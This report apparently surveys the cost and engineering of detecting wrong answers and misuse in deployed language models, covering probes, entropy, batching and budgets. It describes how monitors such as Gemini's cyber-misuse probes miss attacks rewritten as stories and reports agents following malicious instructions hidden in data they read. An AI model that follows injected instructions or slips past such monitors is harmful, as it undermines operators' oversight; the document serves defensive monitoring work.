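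With the other three, an operator can have either reasoning or logprobs, but not both. The logprobs are for an answer given without reasoning, which may differ from the one the model would give after reasoning.

Sampling still works with reasoning switched on, because the discrete version of semantic entropy only counts answers. But the operator pays for the reasoning in every sample and can't use temperature to control how much the samples vary. The operator can instead pass the finished answer to an open model with a probe, since Obeso and colleagues' probes worked almost as well on text from other models.

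### What a short list does to entropy

Entropy needs the probability of every token in the vocabulary, and a list of the top 20 tokens leaves out the rest. The missing tokens have almost no probability when the model is confident, so the omission matters most when the model is unsure.

In the earlier example, one token has probability 0.5 and fifty others have 0.01 each, which gives a true entropy of 2.65 nats. The top 20 include the first token and nineteen of the others, and their terms in the entropy sum add up to only 1.22 nats. Rescaling the 20 probabilities to sum to one gives 1.40 nats, which is still far too low.

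An operator can do better by using the last probability on the list. The listed probabilities sum to 0.69, so the missing tokens share 0.31, and none of them can be more probable than the twentieth token. The true entropy is therefore at least

H ≥ −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ − r ln p₂₀

where the sum covers the listed tokens and r is the missing probability. Here the extra term is 0.31 × 4.61 = 1.43, which brings the total to 2.65. The bound is exact in this example because all the missing tokens have the same probability as the twentieth. In general, the true entropy will be somewhat higher.

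The top-two margin avoids the problem, since it needs only two tokens, though Pawar and colleagues got just one per position from GPT-5.4.

Activations are harder to get than logprobs. OpenAI's API reference lists the extra data developers can request, including search results and logprobs but not activations. A probe has to run inside the software that runs the network, so either the provider builds it or the operator hosts an open model.

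### Finding the right activations in a shared batch

A linear probe adds very little computation. It takes about 8,000 operations on a vector of 4,096 numbers, while a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 billion to process one token. The main difficulty is getting the right vector to the probe.

To use a GPU efficiently, a serving engine (the software that runs a model for many users) processes tokens from several requests in one forward pass. Suppose one pass processes the last three tokens of request A's prompt while generating the twelfth token of B's answer and the fifth of C's. Each layer then produces a table with five rows, three for A and one each for B and C. On the next step, A needs only one row, so B moves from row 4 to row 2. A probe that kept reading row 4 to score B's answer would soon be scoring another user's answer instead.

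*Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library from the company Wrynx that solves this for vLLM, a widely used serving engine. At every step, the library reads the order of the requests from the engine's scheduler, along with how many tokens each request has in this pass and how many of its tokens the engine has already processed. It then counts down the rows to find the request and token position for each one. It copies the rows that a probe needs from the GPU to the computer's main memory, where the probe runs.

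In vLLM's version of Llama, each layer returns two tables, and only their sum matches the activations that researchers usually train probes on. A program that reads the right row of just the first table gets a vector of the right length and no error message, but the probe's scores are meaningless. To check for this, Khatri ran the same small models in vLLM and in Transformers, a library that researchers often use, and required the activations to agree to within 0.1%.

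### Waiting for the probe

A probe that can stop an answer has to finish before the model generates the next token, so every request in the batch waits for it. If the probe takes 50 milliseconds on one request in a batch of 32, all 32 users get their next token 50 milliseconds late. vLLM also schedules a whole step before it checks for cancelled requests, so the model usually generates at least one more token after the one that triggered the stop.

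Users of commercial models already notice checks that hold up a response. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-5.6 may pause for several seconds mid-answer while classifiers check the output for cyber or biological misuse. OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra for misaligned behaviour, using a check that runs alongside the model without delaying it.

An asynchronous probe adds little or no delay, but the user may have read a wrong answer before the score arrives. The probe can also fall behind the model. Khatri tested a deliberately slow probe that took 100 milliseconds per token, about twice as long as the model. When the library discarded activations that the probe could not process in time, generation kept its normal speed, but the probe missed about half of the tokens. When the library made the model wait instead, the probe processed every token, but answers took twice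 as long, 5.96 seconds instead of 2.96.

Missing some tokens is acceptable when a probe estimates the accuracy of a day's traffic, but not when it looks for a single wrong date.

### Measured delays

Khatri's main timing test used GPT-2, a very small 2019 model with 124 million parameters, on a laptop without a GPU. Eight probes, each a small neural network, read the activations at eight layers for every token. Together they took 1.28 milliseconds per token, about 2.7% of the model's 47-millisecond step. Eight simpler probes that only measured the length of the activation vector took 0.19 milliseconds.

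The probes' effect on overall speed was too small to measure. Every run with probes was within 7% of the speed without them, and some were faster, so the differences are probably noise. Khatri makes no claim about GPUs, where a model's step is much shorter and the same probe time would be a larger share of it.

These timings don't include the effect of turning off CUDA graphs, a standard speed-up in which the GPU replays a recorded sequence of operations instead of waiting for new instructions. The operator has to turn them off because Undercurrent's vLLM version reads activations through Python code that the replay skips. This can slow down every request, including those without a probe, and Khatri doesn't report by how much. The vLLM version has also only been validated with a single worker process, a serious limit for models that need several GPUs.

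Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, measured how much capturing activations from one layer of Qwen2.5-7B slows the model down. Gao found no measurable delay with one request at a time and a 0.067% delay with eight at once. The captured activations took up 4 to 41 mebibytes, depending on the length of the text. These figures don't include running a probe, but they suggest that reading one layer needn't slow a model down much. A probe that uses only the last token needs to copy far less, about 8 kilobytes for a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers.

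### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the most detailed public account of probes in a commercial product. It describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. These probes detect misuse rather than wrong answers, but a probe for errors would face many of the same engineering problems.

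Their probe reads the activations of every token in the prompt from a layer halfway through the model. A small neural network processes each token's vector, and the probe gives the token a score v and a weight α. It then takes a weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

score = maxₜ (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ)

where each sum covers the ten tokens ending at position t. The full probe does this with ten sets of scores and weights, called heads.

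Averaging over short windows helps because Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and a short attack barely changes the average over a prompt that long. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 harmless tokens that each score −1 and 100 attack tokens that each score 10. The average over the whole prompt is about −0.999, almost the same as for a harmless prompt, but a window inside the attack averages 10.

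The table shows how much this matters. The probes' training data contained only short prompts, except where noted.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over all tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
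| Windowed probe | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fitted in the accelerators' memory. With a maximum, a longer prompt gives more chances for a false alarm. A linear probe that used the highest value of a moving average missed only 1.7% of the long attacks but flagged 13.6% of the long ordinary prompts.

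A probe for factual errors could fail in the same way if it averages over a long answer with one wrong date. Obeso and colleagues avoided this by scoring each token separately.

Kramár and colleagues estimate that the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check every prompt. With a false alarm on ordinary traffic weighted ten times as heavily as a missed attack, its error rate was 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3.7% for the smaller Flash-Lite. The windowed probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21%.

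A cascade, in which the probe decided the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to Flash, had a slightly lower error than either monitor alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of Flash alone. The error bars overlap, so the saving is much better established than the reduction in error. The paper gives the share of prompts sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another. The lower figure fits the reported cost better, because checking 8% of prompts with Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as checking all of them.

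### The same probe in a different batch

The batch can also affect the activations. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 rounds to 1,000 at each step, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) rounds to 1,010. GPUs often add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, so a probe may get slightly different inputs from the ones it was trained on.

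In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes to classify film reviews and text messages from the activations of three open models. Khatri then tested whether the probes' classifications changed when the batch size varied between 4 and 16 and the number format between 32 and 16 bits.

Only 0.076% of the verdicts changed when the probes read the last token of the prompt, compared with 2.8% when they read the twentieth generated token. Almost all of this increase came from differences in the generated text. A rounding difference can change which of two closely scored tokens the model picks, and the text then continues differently. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing the batch size led to a different twentieth token for 25% of the inputs. Verdicts changed in 12.9% of cases where the generated text had diverged, but in only 0.15% where the recorded tokens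 matched.

The changes went in both directions about equally, and the AUROC hardly moved. Rounding should therefore do little harm to a threshold applied to thousands of answers. It matters more to someone who wants to reproduce a particular decision, for example after a complaint. With 32-bit numbers, changing only the batch size changed no verdicts in 201,960 comparisons, but that format takes twice the memory.

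These results may be optimistic for error detection. The probes were right on about 90% of examples. Probes for factual errors are often less accurate, so more of their scores may fall near the threshold. Live services also use batches much larger than 16.

One combination, Gemma-3-4B in float16 (another 16-bit format), failed completely. Some of the model's activations were too large to store, and every value from the middle layer onwards became invalid. A service should check for invalid values before using a probe's score.

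### Labels and model updates

Every method needs some graded answers to set a threshold. Certifying that an error detector's false positive rate is at most 5% takes at least 59 independent correct answers, the same minimum as for Dong and colleagues' stopping rules. A 10% limit takes at least 29. Ten answers to the same question don't count as ten independent cases. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent cases, too few for the procedure to certify a threshold at either level.

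A probe needs many more labels because it also has to learn to recognize errors. Google's training set had 3,175 examples, many of them labelled by security experts. Errors in long answers can also be expensive to label. Obeso and colleagues' system searched the web for every name and date.

Some of this work has to be repeated for every new model. The questions can stay the same, but the new model will answer them differently, so its answers need grading too. Software can grade answers to questions that have a short reference answer, but a person or another model has to grade open-ended answers. Khatri warns that a new prompt template can also degrade a probe.

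A classifier fitted to some models' uncertainty scores can fail on another model. In *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) score an answer by how much its probability would change if the model's weights changed slightly. They trained a classifier to predict errors from the scores of three models and applied it to a fourth. The average AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.49, no better than guessing. The four models came from different developers or generations, so an update to the same model would probably reduce the classifier's performance less, but the operator can't know that without testing.

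### False alarms and human review

False alarms add up when a system checks the same task repeatedly. If each check has a 5% false positive rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40.1%

If a task has ten independent checks, each would need a false positive rate of about 0.5% to keep the rate for the whole task at 5%. Checks within one task are usually related, which lowers the rate for the task somewhat, so an operator should measure false positives per task.

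In Gao's tests on AI agents, probes had to predict whether an agent would follow malicious instructions hidden in the data it was reading. Thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on new tasks. With a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, one probe caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions, even though its AUROC was 0.92.

Reviewing flagged answers can easily cost more than flagging them. If a service flags 5,000 answers a day and each takes three minutes to check, the reviews take 250 hours a day, or about 31 people working eight-hour days. When errors are rare, most of this time goes to answers that were right. Gao didn't measure review costs, and papers that compare detectors usually leave them out too.

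### Privacy

Activations are derived from what users write, so storing them raises privacy questions even if the operator deletes the text. Someone with access to them could train another probe to guess a sensitive trait, such as a user's health. Undercurrent logs the size and number format of the activations instead of their values, and by default it removes the prompt when it sends results to another server. Its documentation advises operators to tell users what they monitor and to keep the data only as long as necessary.

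Training a probe requires storing some activations. At 8 kilobytes per token, one layer's activations for 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens would take about 800 gigabytes. Storing them only for each answer's last token would take less than 1 gigabyte.

### A budget for 100,000 questions a day

Grünefeld and colleagues timed several methods on an H100, a data-centre GPU, using models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, which allows a rough comparison. Semantic entropy with ten samples took 5.2 to 11.3 seconds per question, on top of the time to generate the answer. Their own score took 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, but it needs a backward pass through the network, which serving engines don't normally run.

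The budget below is for a company that hosts Llama 3.2 3B, the model for which semantic entropy took 8.94 seconds per question. Sampling ten answers without clustering them took 8.18 seconds, so one answer takes about 0.82 seconds, and 100,000 answers take about 23 GPU-hours. The other assumptions are:

- A GPU costs $3 an hour.
- The probe adds 5% to the time for generating answers, about twice the share that Khatri measured on the laptop.
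- Grading an answer takes two minutes of work at $30 an hour, so it costs $1.
- Entropy and semantic entropy each need 500 graded answers, and the probe needs 3,500.
- The company repeats the grading every 90 days, when it updates the model.

| Daily cost | One-pass entropy | Probe | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra GPU time | almost none | 1.1 hours | 248 hours |
| Cost of GPU time | about $0 | $3 | $745 |
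| Grading | $6 | $39 | $6 |
| Total | $6 | $42 | $751 |

Labels make up most of the probe's cost, while computation makes up nearly all of the cost of semantic entropy. A serving engine that batches requests would need much less GPU time in total, but semantic entropy should still take roughly ten times as much as generating the answers. The table leaves out the engineering work for the probe and any slowdown from losing CUDA graphs. A 20% slowdown in generation would add 4.5 GPU-hours a day, four times as much as the probe uses.

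The delay for users can be much shorter than the total GPU time, because the ten samples can run in parallel. Clustering can start only after all ten finish, and it took 0.6 to 0.8 seconds in Grünefeld and colleagues' tests.

Sampling is more expensive with a rented reasoning model. If one answer costs 2 cents, a company that handles 100,000 questions a day would pay $20,000 a day to sample ten more answers to each. With GPT-6 Astra, the company couldn't use entropy or a probe on the model's own activations instead.

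All three detectors look cheap compared with human review. If the company flags 5% of its answers and each takes three minutes to check at $30 an hour, the reviews cost $7,500 a day. Semantic entropy costs $745 a day more than one-pass entropy, so it would pay for itself if it caught the same errors with 10% fewer reviews. That reduction is plausible for full-sentence answers but unlikely for answers of a few words, where a single pass predicts errors about as well as semantic entropy does.
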